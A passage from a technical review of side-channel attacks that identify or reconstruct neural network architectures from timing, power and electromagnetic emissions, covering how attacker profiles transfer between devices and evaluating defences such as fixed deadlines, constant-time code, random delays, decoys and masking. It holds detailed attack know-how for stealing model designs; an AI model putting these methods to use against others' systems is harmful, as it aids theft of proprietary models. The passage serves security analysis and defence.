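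Multiplying densities helps only against noise that changes from run to run. If the victim's stick always ran network A one millisecond slower than the attacker's, each new timing would add evidence for network B.

### Why the profile needed no adaptation

A latency profile transfers to another device when the timing gaps between candidate networks are much larger than the spread of a single network's timings, including any variation between devices. Won and colleagues found that the timing differences between their accelerator sticks were negligible compared with the gaps between networks.

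Separate measurements on the same type of stick show roughly what the proportions are. In *Edge Devices Inference Performance Comparison*, Tobiasz, Graszka and colleagues (2023) timed several networks without their final classification layers, usually 1,024 times each, to help engineers choose hardware. The table gives the mean latency in milliseconds, followed by the standard deviation, for square images of two widths.

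| Network | Mean, 224 pixels | Range, 224 pixels | Mean, 512 pixels | Range, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 24.81 ± 0.31 | 24.06–25.44 | 106.94 ± 0.48 | 105.60–108.00 |
| InceptionV3 | 28.77 ± 0.28 | 27.70–29.55 | 176.08 ± 0.62 | 173.58–177.87 |
| ResNet50 | 38.42 ± 0.27 | 37.59–39.14 | 171.78 ± 0.66 | 169.68–175.44 |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 49.50 ± 0.38 | 48.18–50.26 | 178.09 ± 0.46 | 176.53–179.37 |
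| VGG16 | 100.10 ± 0.27 | 99.34–100.98 | 533.86 ± 0.71 | 531.54–536.14 |

With the smaller images, the ranges do not overlap. The narrowest gap, between MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3, is about 13 standard deviations. The signal-to-noise ratio, calculated as it was for AES traces, is about 8,000, compared with about 0.025 on the SAKURA-G boards that ran AES in hardware.

The other reason is that manufacturing variation affects power more directly than time. Two copies of a chip should take the same number of clock cycles for the same work even if they draw different amounts of current. Their clocks can run at slightly different speeds, but this matters much less for a total latency than for a power trace. A 0.1% clock error would make the attacker apply a power template to the wrong points in a trace, but it changes ResNet50's latency on the stick by only 0.04 milliseconds, a seventh of its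 normal variation. The stick would have to run about 7% fast or slow before the attacker confused two of the five networks.

With the larger images, InceptionV3 and EfficientNetV2B0 are only 2 milliseconds apart, or 1.1%. If the timings were normally distributed, one timing would still tell them apart about 97% of the time when the attacker profiles and attacks the same stick. But if the victim's stick ran 1.1% slower than the attacker's, it would run InceptionV3 in the time the attacker expects for EfficientNetV2B0. The order of the networks from fastest to slowest also changes with image size, so the attacker has to know the size or profile every possible size.

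Tobiasz and colleagues also tested the Jetson Nano, a small computer with its own GPU, where the standard deviation of the timings was on average 8.77 times as large as on the other devices. With 224-pixel images, InceptionV3 took 27.51 milliseconds (standard deviation 4.49) and ResNet50 took 28.47 (standard deviation 4.98). A single timing would distinguish these two networks correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the stick, their times differ by almost 10 milliseconds.

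### Identical devices that run at different speeds

Two victim sticks are a small sample. When Golder and colleagues compared 30 AES boards, they found one clear outlier. If one stick in 30 were an outlier in its timing, a test on two sticks would include no outliers 93% of the time. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment on more sticks.

The best evidence on how much timing varies between copies comes from a different device, the Jetson AGX Xavier. In *Snowflakes at the Edge*, Abdelhafez, Halawa and colleagues (2021) ran image classifiers on 13 nominally identical boards, with clock frequencies fixed, the boards kept cool and non-essential services switched off. Latency still varied, mostly within about 5% of the average for all boards, but from 10% below to 20% above it for some networks. Power varied more, mostly within 10% but sometimes from 30% below to 20% above. Between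 pairs of boards, the difference in latency was statistically significant in 77% of cases and the difference in power in 99%.

These results support the claim that timing transfers better than power, but also show that differences between copies of the same device are not always negligible. Suppose the attacker's device ran 5% faster than average and the victim's 5% slower. Based on the stick's averages, the attacker would expect MobileNetV2 to take 23.6 milliseconds and InceptionV3 to take 27.3. The victim's device would run MobileNetV2 in 26.1 milliseconds, which is closer to the time expected for InceptionV3, so the attacker would misidentify the network even after repeating the measurement.

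Profiling several copies of the accelerator can help, as it does in attacks on AES. Abdelhafez and colleagues trained a model to predict the latency of a convolution on a board left out of its training data. Training on several boards instead of one reduced the model's typical error by about 20% to 80%. They point out that the remaining variation between boards limits the accuracy of any such model.

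Won and colleagues tested only sticks of the same model. Changing the device model can reduce accuracy far more. *InferNet* (2023), which identifies networks from GPU profiles, became much less accurate when the profile came from a different GPU.

### A busy host

The attacker times the stick through its host, so the measurement includes any delay the host adds. Tobiasz and colleagues obtained their small standard deviations using a desktop host with 128 gigabytes of memory. Timings could vary more in a product with a cheap host that is also recording video or sending data.

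A neural network's running time on phones can vary much more in everyday use than in a laboratory, even when the phones have the same chip. *Machine Learning at Facebook*, which describes how the company runs neural networks on users' devices, reports that latency usually varied by less than 5% in the company's test laboratory. In everyday use, one layer of an important network took 2.02 milliseconds on average on iPhones with the same chip, with a standard deviation of 1.92 milliseconds. The likely causes of this variation include other apps, heat and ageing batteries.

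If timings varied that much on a victim's device, it would take about 380 independent timings to distinguish two networks whose running times differ by 16% with 95% reliability. That estimate is optimistic because a hot or overloaded phone may stay slow throughout, so its timings would not be independent. Timings should vary less on dedicated accelerators, which makes them easier to profile. Facebook's engineers give predictable running time as one of the main reasons for using them.

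### Adding candidates to the list

With nine candidate networks, the attacker can expect large gaps between their latencies. Adding more candidates within the same latency range makes the gaps smaller but doesn't change the spread of each network's timings.

Suppose N candidates are evenly spaced over a range of R milliseconds, and each one's timings form a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The gap between neighbours is g = R / (N − 1). If the attacker always chooses the nearest candidate, the average success rate is

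S = (1/N) × [1 + (N − 1)(2Φ(g / 2σ) − 1)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed measurement is less than its mean plus z standard deviations. The table uses a range of 25 to 100 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 0.3, close to the figures for the stick with 224-pixel images. It assumes that the attacker's stick and the victim's are identical.

| Candidates | Gap | Success with one timing | Success with the average of 16 timings |
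|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.4 ms | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.5 ms | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.76 ms | 80% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.38 ms | 47% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.15 ms | 20% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 ms | 10% | 38% |

For long lists of candidates, the success rate with one timing approaches 100 divided by the number of candidates. One timing can therefore distinguish about a hundred positions in this range, however many networks share them. Averaging 16 timings reduces the noise to a quarter, which makes it possible to distinguish about four times as many positions.

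The attack would do worse on real devices than the last column suggests. With 200 candidates, the midpoint between neighbours is only 0.19 milliseconds from each, or about 0.3% of a typical latency in this range. If the two sticks differed by more than that, more timings would only make the attacker more confident in the wrong network.

Evenly spaced latencies are also the best case. If nine latencies fell at random in the same range, there would be a 39% chance that at least two were within half a millisecond of each other. A single timing would confuse two networks that close at least a fifth of the time. The nine networks in *Time to Leak* were less likely to have such close latencies, because adding layers to a network of the same family usually makes it slower.

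When developers modify a standard design, many of the variants have nearly the same latency. For *nn-Meter*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2021) generated 2,000 variants of each of 12 well-known networks by randomly changing the number of channels and the filter sizes in every layer. On an Intel vision processor, all 2,000 variants of GoogleNet took between 12.2 and 24.4 milliseconds. If the timings of each variant had a standard deviation of 0.3 milliseconds, as in the table above, one timing would identify the right variant less than 1% of the time.

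Calculating the latencies of thousands of candidate networks, instead of measuring them, would be too imprecise for an attacker. The best predictor that Zhang and colleagues built for the Intel processor was within 10% of the true latency for 83.4% of the networks. Adding up the times of individual operations gave 33.86 milliseconds for MobileNetV2, which took only 22.64 milliseconds because the software merges some operations.

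Electromagnetic emissions can distinguish networks that take about equally long to run. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, recorded the emissions of a Jetson Nano while it ran 15 well-known networks. NASNetMobile took about as long as EfficientNetB4, and MobileNetV3small about as long as MobileNetV2, so total time could not reliably distinguish all 15. But NASNetMobile's signal, unlike EfficientNetB4's, often dropped almost to zero. They also trained a neural network to classify the traces, using several copies of each architecture with different random weights so that the classifier would have to recognise the architecture. They profiled and attacked the same device, so the experiment does not test transfer.

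### A network that is not on the list

Won and colleagues did not test any unknown networks. The density rule would still match such a network to one of the profiled ones. If the victim's timing in the earlier example were 35 milliseconds, B's density would be about 10⁻⁶³, roughly 10²⁴ times A's. The rule would pick B, even though neither network could plausibly have produced that timing.

An attacker can partly fix this by rejecting any timing with a very low probability density under every candidate. But an unknown network may take as long as a known one. If nine candidates are spread over 25 to 100 milliseconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 milliseconds, the timings within three standard deviations of a candidate cover about a fifth of the range. An attacker who accepts those timings would misidentify about a fifth of unknown networks if their timings were spread evenly over the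 range. Adding candidates leaves fewer networks off the list but covers more of the range, so the attacker would misidentify a larger share of the networks still off it.

This limits the attack most where the architecture is a valuable secret. A company that has changed the width of every layer has more to hide about its design than one that uses a standard ResNet, but its network is not on a list of standard names. The ResNet variants that Zhang and colleagues generated took between 10.7 and 145.5 milliseconds on the Intel processor, so a modified ResNet could easily match the latency of an unrelated network.

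### What the name reveals

The experiment measured how often the attacker chose the correct network name from nine candidates. If the network is unmodified, the attacker can look up its published architecture from the name alone, including the number and sizes of its layers.

Won and colleagues also say that the attacker can then use available techniques to recover the remaining hyperparameters, the design choices that the name does not settle. They infer this from earlier work by Duddu and colleagues and did not test it on the sticks. Duddu's search found substitutes with similar accuracy but did not recover the original architectures. The timing attack also does not reveal any weights. Won's group later recovered both the architecture and the weights of networks used with this stick in *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), but they took them from the host's memory instead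 of inferring them from timing.

More recent work also chooses from a closed list to identify language models in the cloud. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) uses the size and timing of encrypted network traffic to identify which of ten models is answering a user, then adds ten more models to test how well the attack scales. These traffic patterns depend on the model, the provider's servers, and how the software divides the answer into packets. A match therefore identifies a known service, but does not by itself reveal the model's layers. The attacker also has less need for a profile that transfers between devices, since anyone can usually send prompts to the same public service the victim uses.

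## What happens to architecture recovery when the hardware or software differs?

Changing the hardware or software usually makes architecture recovery less accurate, because it alters how long each layer takes and what signal it gives off. The most detailed measurements of this loss come from ModelSpy, an attack that Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* in 2026. ModelSpy picks up a GPU's electromagnetic emissions from several metres away. It identified the type of layer correctly at 97.6% of points in the signal with a profile from the same GPU model, but at only 70.5% with a profile from another generation of GPU. Changing only the software library reduced accuracy to 66.9% in one test.

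### Changes that rescale latencies and changes that reorder them

In the earlier latency example, arithmetic limited the speed of the second convolution and memory limited the fully connected layer. Suppose the same imaginary chip runs two networks, each made of just one of these layers. The table gives their latencies, excluding fixed overhead, before and after four changes.

| Setting | Convolution | Fully connected |
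|---|---|---|
| Original chip | 37.7 ms | 41.0 ms |
| Arithmetic and memory twice as fast | 18.9 ms | 20.5 ms |
| Memory four times as fast | 37.7 ms | 10.3 ms |
| Half as many bytes per number | 37.7 ms | 20.5 ms |
| Ten inputs in one batch | 377 ms | 41.5 ms |

Doubling both speeds shortens both latencies by the same factor, so the convolution is still slightly faster. Each of the other changes reverses the order. Faster memory and smaller numbers help only the layer that memory limits. Batching also helps that layer, because the chip moves the layer's 4 million weights once and uses them for all ten inputs.

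Real changes have similar effects:

| Change | Typical effect on latencies |
|---|---|
| Different accelerator | Reorders them, unless its arithmetic and memory are faster or slower by the same factor |
| New compiler, library or driver version | Reorders them if it changes how the chip runs some layers |
| Lower numeric precision | Rescales them if arithmetic and data movement speed up equally, otherwise reorders them |
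| Fused layers | Reorders them, favouring networks with many operations that can merge |
| Batching | Reorders them, favouring networks that memory limits |
| Shared load | Rescales them if programs take equal turns, reorders them if programs compete for memory |
| Network delay | Adds the same average time to all of them, plus noise |

Fusing layers means running consecutive operations as one, which avoids writing out the intermediate result. Suppose network A is a single 12-millisecond convolution, and network B is a 10-millisecond convolution followed by a 3-millisecond activation function. A is faster until a new compiler version fuses B's two operations and removes most of those 3 milliseconds.

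An accelerator's design can also make a larger layer run faster than a smaller one. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI* (2025), studied the smallest version of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator design from Nvidia. It runs up to eight filters at once, so a layer with 20 filters needs three rounds and takes about three times as long as a layer with one filter. A round with 1, 2, 4 or 8 filters finishes much sooner than one with 3, 5, 6 or 7. A layer with eight filters is therefore faster than one with seven.

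Network delay makes it harder to identify a model by timing it over the internet. On the Neural Compute Stick 2, MobileNetV2 takes 24.8 milliseconds and InceptionV3 takes 28.8, so an attacker can almost always tell them apart from one local timing. If the network delay varied with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the attacker would be right only about 65% of the time from one timing. Averaging 18 timings would raise this to 95%, but only if the attacker knew the average delay.

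Rescaling can also defeat an attack, even though it preserves the order of the networks by latency. The attacker has a latency for only one network on the victim's device, so they can't rank it against others. That latency could come from a fast network on a slow device or a slow network on a fast device.

Taking the ratio of two latencies from the same device would cancel out the device's speed. In measurements by Tobiasz and colleagues, going from 224-pixel to 512-pixel images multiplied MobileNetV2's latency by 4.3, ResNet50's by 4.5 and InceptionV3's by 6.1. An attacker could compare such ratios if the victim's network accepted both image sizes. The ratios would be much less reliable if a hardware or software change affected some layers more than others.

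### How well one device predicts another

Engineers face a related problem in hardware-aware architecture search, where a program looks for a network that is both accurate and fast enough on a particular device. Timing every candidate takes too long, so researchers have studied how well latencies on one device predict those on another. These studies don't involve attacks, but they provide the best available figures for how much the ranking of networks by latency changes between devices.

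Lu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *One Proxy Device Is Enough for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search*, compared devices by Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between network i's positions in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. If two devices rank four networks the same way except for swapping the middle two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8.

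Lu and colleagues sampled 10,000 variants of MobileNetV2. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the root-mean-square change in a network's position.

| Devices | Rank correlation | Typical change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of four tablets | Above 0.98 | Less than 580 places |
| A tablet and a desktop processor | 0.78 | 1,900 places |
| A tablet and a desktop GPU | 0.72 | 2,200 places |
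| Unrelated rankings | 0 | 4,100 places |

Correlations were also mostly close to or above 0.9 within groups of desktop processors, GPUs and FPGA designs. Some of these figures are less direct, because Lu and colleagues used tables of layer times for the desktop processors and a performance model for the FPGAs. They also found correlations above 0.9 for more than half of the pairs among the 100 highest-ranked phones, using published latencies of 22 networks.

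They explain the pattern with the roofline model. If arithmetic limits every network on both devices, or memory limits every network on both, the latencies differ only by a constant factor and their order stays the same. Arithmetic limited most of the sampled networks on the tablets, which helps to explain the very high correlations. A more varied set of networks could give lower correlations.

A correlation of 0.9 is good enough for architecture search, which only has to find a network close to the best and whose accuracy estimates are no more precise than that. But an attacker has to identify one particular network. Even at 0.98, a typical network in a long list can move past hundreds of others in the ranking, so the order alone would not identify it.

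A few measurements from the new device can improve a latency prediction. Akhauri and Abdelfattah (2024), in *On Latency Predictors for Neural Architecture Search*, trained a predictor on many latencies from several devices, then fine-tuned it on a handful of networks timed on the new device. It beat earlier methods on 11 of 12 difficult tasks, by 22.5% on average. Part of the gain came from letting the predictor represent the same operation differently for each device.

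This approach is of limited use to an attacker because it requires timing known networks on the target, which is equivalent to fine-tuning an AES profile on labelled target traces. An attacker who owns a copy of the target can do this, but could also just time every candidate. Lu and colleagues estimate that timing 5,000 networks at 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours. That is a serious burden for engineers who support thousands of device types, but not for an attacker with one target.

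### ModelSpy on other GPUs and other software

A signal recorded throughout a run reveals more than the total latency does. Parts of a GPU, such as its memory clock and voltage regulators, constantly emit radio signals. Memory traffic changes the strength of these signals as a neural network runs, so different layers produce different patterns. ModelSpy uses another neural network to label each moment of the signal with a layer type, then estimates settings such as filter size.

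Xiao and colleagues first trained their model on labelled records of memory activity from 2,300 architectures, which a GPU's own profiling software can produce. They then fine-tuned it on emissions from 260 more architectures and tested it on another 260 not used in training. It worked from up to about 6 metres away and through walls.

Besides identifying layer types, ModelSpy got 94.0% of layer settings right on unseen architectures. However, its list of layers needed an average of 0.14 corrections per layer, or about 14 for a network with 100 layers. This rate can be high even when 97.6% of the signal has the right label, because a short layer takes up little of the signal but still counts as a layer. When Xiao and colleagues trained reconstructed versions of four well-known networks, the reconstructions still came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

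These results come from profiling and attacking the same GPU model. Xiao and colleagues then used each of five Nvidia cards to attack the other four:

| Profiling and victim GPUs | Layer type correct | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Different models, both RTX 30 series | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Different models, both RTX 40 series | 85.5% | 79.6% |
| Different series | 70.5% | 67.7% |

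The best pair reached 95.4% for layer types and the worst 60.3%. It is hard to tell from even the best figure whether the recovered architecture would be usable, because Xiao and colleagues do not report how many corrections are needed after a change of GPU. ModelSpy could also score well on this measure by labelling nearly everything a convolution, if the network spends most of its time on convolutions.

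They report no test on a second card of the same model. But the cards in the best pair were different models as well as different units, and accuracy fell by only about two points. Switching to a second card of the same model would probably also reduce accuracy only slightly, unless that card were an outlier like Device 18 in the AES experiments.

Software mattered as much as GPU generation. Xiao and colleagues tested PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for running neural networks, on the same GPU model. The table shows the percentage of the signal that the attack labeled with the correct layer type.

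| Library used for profiling | Victim uses PyTorch | Victim uses TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 97.1% | 66.9% |
| TensorFlow | 82.8% | 94.8% |
| Both | 97.5% | 95.0% |

The libraries can run the same layer in different ways. For example, a convolution can use ordinary matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform, which produce visibly different signals. One of the test networks used both in a single run. Profiling with both libraries solved the problem, as profiling several software versions did for AES. Xiao and colleagues also handled fused layers by adding combinations such as "convolution plus activation" to the list of layer types. They report little loss of accuracy but give no figures.

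They did not train on several GPU models and then attack an unseen one. PD-Net takes this approach for AES, but it is unclear whether it would help as much here as it does for AES. They also report no tests of different driver versions or numeric precisions. Every test used batches of at least 64 inputs, and a device that handles one input at a time would give a much shorter signal.

Like *DNN Latency Sequencing*, ModelSpy needs a list of layers and settings that includes those used by the target. Xiao and colleagues say it has difficulty with settings missing from its training data, such as filters with an even width. It reconstructed variants of BERT, an early language model. But large language models often run on several GPUs, and the researchers leave that case to future work.

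### Power and timing on NVDLA

Gupta and colleagues used power traces to recover the settings of individual layers on NVDLA. Layers with larger filters took longer to run, and those that moved the filter in larger steps took less time. Power also helped distinguish settings that had the same running time. For example, a layer with eight filters took as long as a layer with one but drew more power.

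The researchers profiled about 42 small networks and trained eight attack networks, most of which recovered one property each. They then attacked LeNet, a network for recognising handwritten digits. Accuracy ranged from 95% for pooling type to 100% for filter size.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Gupta and colleagues calculated them from 100 traces of LeNet's first convolution and pooling layers. The first convolution has only one filter size, so the 100% means that the attack picked the same correct size from three options 100 times.

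The NVDLA study describes only one board, an FPGA running the smallest version of NVDLA because the larger ones did not fit. It calls the method portable to other hardware but reports no test on a second board, a larger NVDLA or any of the Nvidia products that contain NVDLA. A version that ran a different number of filters at once would divide layers into different rounds, so the attacker would probably need a new profile.

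### How often researchers change the device

It is hard to say how common cross-device tests are. The 2024 survey by Horváth and colleagues lists 27 works on physical side channels in neural networks, 16 of which recover at least part of an architecture. It classifies them by goal, platform and method, among other things, but does not record whether the profiling device and the target were separate units. It does list access to a profiling device "identical to the device under attack" among the capabilities these attacks commonly assume.

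One of their experiments illustrates why that assumption matters. They recorded a chip running convolutions with 1-by-4 and 2-by-2 filters, and the traces looked almost the same except for a slight difference in duration. An attacker could use that difference on the same chip, but a slightly faster or slower target could hide it.

The survey leaves out attacks that measure time in software, such as *Time to Leak*, which used separate units. Among attacks published since, ModelSpy tested other GPU models and another library, while the NVDLA attack and *DNN Latency Sequencing* each used one machine. A 2025 survey by Mohammadi and colleagues names compiler optimisation, mixed numeric precision and hardware scheduling as reasons neural network traces are unpredictable. Measuring their effect on transfer would require changing one at a time between profiling and attack, as Xiao and colleagues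 did with the library.

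## Which defences stop a profile from transferring?

A profile cannot transfer if the secret no longer affects what the attacker measures. Constant-time code and fixed response times can remove the secret's effect on timing, but not on power or electromagnetic emission. Random delays, decoys and dummy layers only obscure the leakage, and attackers have overcome some of them by profiling a device with the defence switched on. Masking makes attacks on AES harder but not impossible.

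### Differences between devices as protection

When manufacturing differences make a profile fail, the target's traces still contain information about the secret. An attacker can recover the secret by profiling several boards, by using correlation power analysis, or by adjusting the profile with unlabelled target traces, as Cao and colleagues did.

Manufacturers do not control this variation either, so some pairs of devices will be nearly identical.

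Adapting a profile to the target is harder when the secret is an architecture, because all the target's traces have the same label. But copies of an accelerator usually differ in speed by only a few per cent, which is too little to stop an attacker from telling which of a few standard networks is running.

A defence is convincing only if it withstands an attacker who profiles a device with the defence switched on. This is realistic, because anyone who buys a copy of a protected product gets the defence too.

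### Fixed response times

An owner can hold back every answer until a fixed deadline, so that all networks appear to take the same time. The table applies this defence to the latencies that Tobiasz and colleagues measured on the Neural Compute Stick 2 with 224-pixel images. The deadlines of 50.5 and 101 milliseconds allow for the slowest run of each network.

| Network | No padding | One deadline | Two deadlines |
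|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 24.8 ms | 101 ms | 50.5 ms |
| InceptionV3 | 28.8 ms | 101 ms | 50.5 ms |
| ResNet50 | 38.4 ms | 101 ms | 50.5 ms |
| EfficientNetV2B0 | 49.5 ms | 101 ms | 50.5 ms |
| VGG16 | 100.1 ms | 101 ms | 101 ms |
| Average | 48.3 ms | 101 ms | 60.6 ms |

If the five networks are equally common, padding them all to the slowest makes the average answer take 2.1 times as long, and MobileNetV2's answers take 4.1 times as long. The attacker can then only guess, and is right 20% of the time. Using two deadlines, one for VGG16 and one for the other four networks, adds only 25% to the average latency, but it lets the attacker identify VGG16 and raises the success rate to 40%.

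All owners must use the same deadlines, because if each padded only to their own network's slowest run, the deadline would identify the network.

Several systems control response times to protect users' queries. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) releases answers only at times set by a public schedule. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) proposes sending a language model's output at a constant rate, which trades delay against bandwidth. *Mirage* (2026) delays some answers to hide whether a server had already cached part of a prompt. The extra wait uses no GPU time, so a server can delay answers without producing fewer of them.

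These systems are not designed to hide architectures, so they don't show whether padding would stop an attacker who profiles architectures with padding on. In principle, perfect padding would prevent such an attacker from learning anything from response times. But padding controls only when the answer appears, so an attacker who records a GPU's emissions, as in ModelSpy, could still see when the computation stopped.

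### Constant-time code

Padding the final answer does not help against an attacker who times individual operations. Maji and colleagues, who used such timings to recover weights on microcontrollers, also wrote versions of the operations that take the same time for every input. Their ReLU for an 8-bit number x is

out = ~(x >> 7) & x

Shifting x right by seven places copies its sign bit into all eight positions, and the ~ inverts them. This gives eight zeros if x is −123 and eight ones if x is 123. The & keeps only the bits of x that line up with a one, so the output is 0 in the first case and 123 in the second. The chip runs the same instructions in both cases.

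They also rescaled the floating-point numbers in each layer to a common exponent, which turns them into fixed-point numbers and reduces weight storage by a quarter. The table gives the clock cycles needed for 25 multiplications and additions.

| Chip | Original code | Constant-time code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega328P | 6,828 | 8,541 | +25% |
| ARM Cortex-M0+ | 8,406 | 2,258 | −73% |
| RISC-V | 7,530 | 209 | −97% |

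The new code is much faster on the two 32-bit chips because they handle floating-point numbers in software but can multiply whole numbers in a single cycle.

Maji and colleagues do not report a profiled timing attack on the protected code, but constant durations would leave no timing differences to profile. Correlation power analysis still recovered the sign and size of a weight from the constant-time multiplication. The ReLU also leaked information through power consumption, because eight zero bits and eight one bits have very different Hamming weights.

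*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* hides which activation function a network uses by making five common functions each take exactly 108 cycles on an ARM Cortex-M4. ReLU normally takes 9 cycles, so the new code adds dummy arithmetic to fill the time. Sigmoid, tanh and Swish become 31% to 38% faster on average because the code approximates them, with errors of at most about 0.001. Every tested input took the same number of cycles, so a timing profile could not tell the functions apart. The tests covered single functions, not whole networks, and according to the paper, some compiler optimisations could undo the protection.

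### Random delay

Adding a random delay to each answer is cheaper than padding, but the attacker can average it out. A delay spread evenly between 0 and 50 milliseconds has a standard deviation of

50 / √12 ≈ 14.4 ms

Averaging 100 queries reduces the standard deviation of the delay to 14.4 / √100 ≈ 1.4 milliseconds. The delay also adds 25 milliseconds on average, but an attacker who profiles with the defence on will have measured that. MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3 are 4 milliseconds apart on the stick, so the attacker could distinguish them about 91% of the time with 100 queries and more than 99% of the time with 400.

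An attacker can do better than averaging by looking for timings that only one of the networks can produce. Ignoring the stick's own small variation, only MobileNetV2 can produce a timing below 28.8 milliseconds, and only InceptionV3 can produce one above 74.8 milliseconds. About 8% of each network's timings fall in the range unique to it, so 50 queries would include at least one such timing 98% of the time.

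Averaging repeated measurements would not remove a delay chosen once per device. But if the network accepts two image sizes, the attacker can cancel the delay by subtracting the latency at one size from the latency at the other. Going from 224 to 512 pixels adds 82 milliseconds for MobileNetV2 and 147 for InceptionV3.

*A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) describes a defence that adds random delays to activation functions on a microcontroller. With the delays, ReLU, sigmoid and tanh each took between about 3 and 10 milliseconds, and their timings looked alike on a graph. The researchers estimated that the defence would add about 3% to 11% to the calculation time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs. They tested statistically whether timing depended on the input, but did not try a profiled attack. The mean times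 still differed, at 6.31, 6.72 and 6.81 milliseconds, so timing might still reveal which function was used.

A team with some of the same members broke a similar defence in the 2026 paper on constant-time functions. They built templates from 10,000 timings of each function, taken with the delay on. The mean times were 10.0, 12.4 and 14.5 microseconds, with standard deviations of about 4.5. The correct function clearly had the best score after about 2,000 target timings. The published means and variances suggest that about 100 timings would distinguish sigmoid from tanh 99% of the time.

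Random delay is also weak protection for AES against an attacker who profiles a device with the delay enabled. Wang and colleagues overcame it by training a network on randomly delayed traces. *A Deep-Learning Technique to Locate Cryptographic Operations in Side-Channel Traces* (2024) tested a processor that inserts up to four random instructions between every two program instructions. A neural network could still find the encryption in the trace, and a key-recovery attack then succeeded. Ninan and colleagues found that random delay does help against correlation power analysis.

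### Decoys and dummy layers

*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack called DeepRecon and two defences against it. The attacker runs a program on the victim's computer that repeatedly removes selected machine-learning functions from the processor's shared cache and times how long each takes to reload. A fast load means the victim has just used the function. Counting the fast loads reveals how many layers of each type the network has. These counts should not depend on the machine, so the attacker can profile on a different one.

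One defence runs a tiny decoy network alongside the real one and has it call the same functions. The other adds layers to the real network and splits some of its paths. The table shows the results for ResNet50, where the true counts total about 170.

| Defence | Total error in the counts | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 17.9 s |
| Decoy with one convolution | 1,282 | 23.8 s |
| Decoy with one convolution and one ReLU | 1,612 | 23.9 s |
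| Decoy with two convolutions, two ReLUs and a merge layer | 2,211 | 26.3 s |
| Changes to 3 of the network's 16 blocks | 29 | 24.0 s |

The decoys made inference 33% to 47% slower. Hong and colleagues did not test either defence against an attacker who had built a profile while the defence was running. The simplest decoy looks vulnerable to such an attacker because it left the ReLU count almost correct, at 47 instead of 49, and their analysis found that count the most useful for identifying an architecture. The attacker could learn to rely on it and ignore the inflated counts.

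Later tools disguise the network without changing its outputs. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) splits layers, inserts layers that pass their input through unchanged, and stops the compiler from merging some operations. On ResNet-18, these changes caused an attack that reads a GPU's activity layer by layer to make 44 layer errors, while increasing latency by only 2%.

That attacker had not trained on disguised networks. In *NeuroUnlock*, Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2022) ran the published tool on 2,000 random networks and trained a translation model to turn the disguised layer sequences back into the originals. This reduced errors by an average of 52% on 200 new networks. In one test, a network rebuilt from a recovered architecture was 1.4% less accurate than the original.

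In *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), largely the same team tried to make all layers look alike by reducing the differences in their running time and memory traffic. They allowed latency to rise by 20% or 60%. Running NeuroUnlock to reverse the disguise left 0.9 errors per layer, compared with 0.31 for NeurObfuscator. They do not describe retraining NeuroUnlock on networks disguised by DNN-Alias, so an attacker who did that might make fewer errors.

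A disguise that adds little latency also does little against an attacker who measures only total latency. If ResNet50 ran 2% slower on the Neural Compute Stick 2, its latency would rise from 38.4 to 39.2 milliseconds. It would have to run 29% slower to match the latency of EfficientNetV2B0, the next slower network in the table above.

### Masking

Masking splits a secret value into random shares. The S-box output z is split into a random mask r and z XOR r. If z is 10110010 and r is 01101100, the second share is 11011110.

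Masking makes noise a much bigger obstacle because the attacker has to combine both shares. When traces are noisy, the number needed grows roughly with 1/SNR for an unprotected value and with 1/SNR² for a value split into two shares, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At an SNR of 0.01, masking would therefore require around 100 times as many traces.

Researchers have tested masking extensively against attackers who profile with it switched on, and it does not stop them, as the attacks on the masked ASCAD chip showed. *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks* (Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy, 2024) explains that methods which examine each point in the trace separately cannot detect a masked chip's leakage unless the masks are known. A neural network trained on traces labelled only with z can learn to combine the points. Hiding the masks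 from buyers therefore makes profiling harder but does not prevent it. The conditional GAN framework uses a reference chip to make up for the missing masks.

Masking can also protect a neural network's weights, but the overhead is high. Breier and colleagues cite one hardware design that was 3.5% slower but used 5.9 times the chip area, and another that used 5.5 times the energy. *MACPruning* (2025) instead skips some of the network's operations to reduce the overhead of protection. Masking the values does not hide the architecture, because the number and order of the layers stay the same.

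### Perturbations aimed at the attacker's network

In *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to protect AES with the kind of small changes that let adversarial images fool a neural network. They first altered one sample in each recorded trace so that a trained network would mislabel the trace.

Adding perturbations chosen to fool one network made the attack easier once the attacker trained on the altered traces. Such perturbations can depend on the secret, and the attacker's network learned to use them as clues, which cut the number of traces needed from about 100 to about 20.

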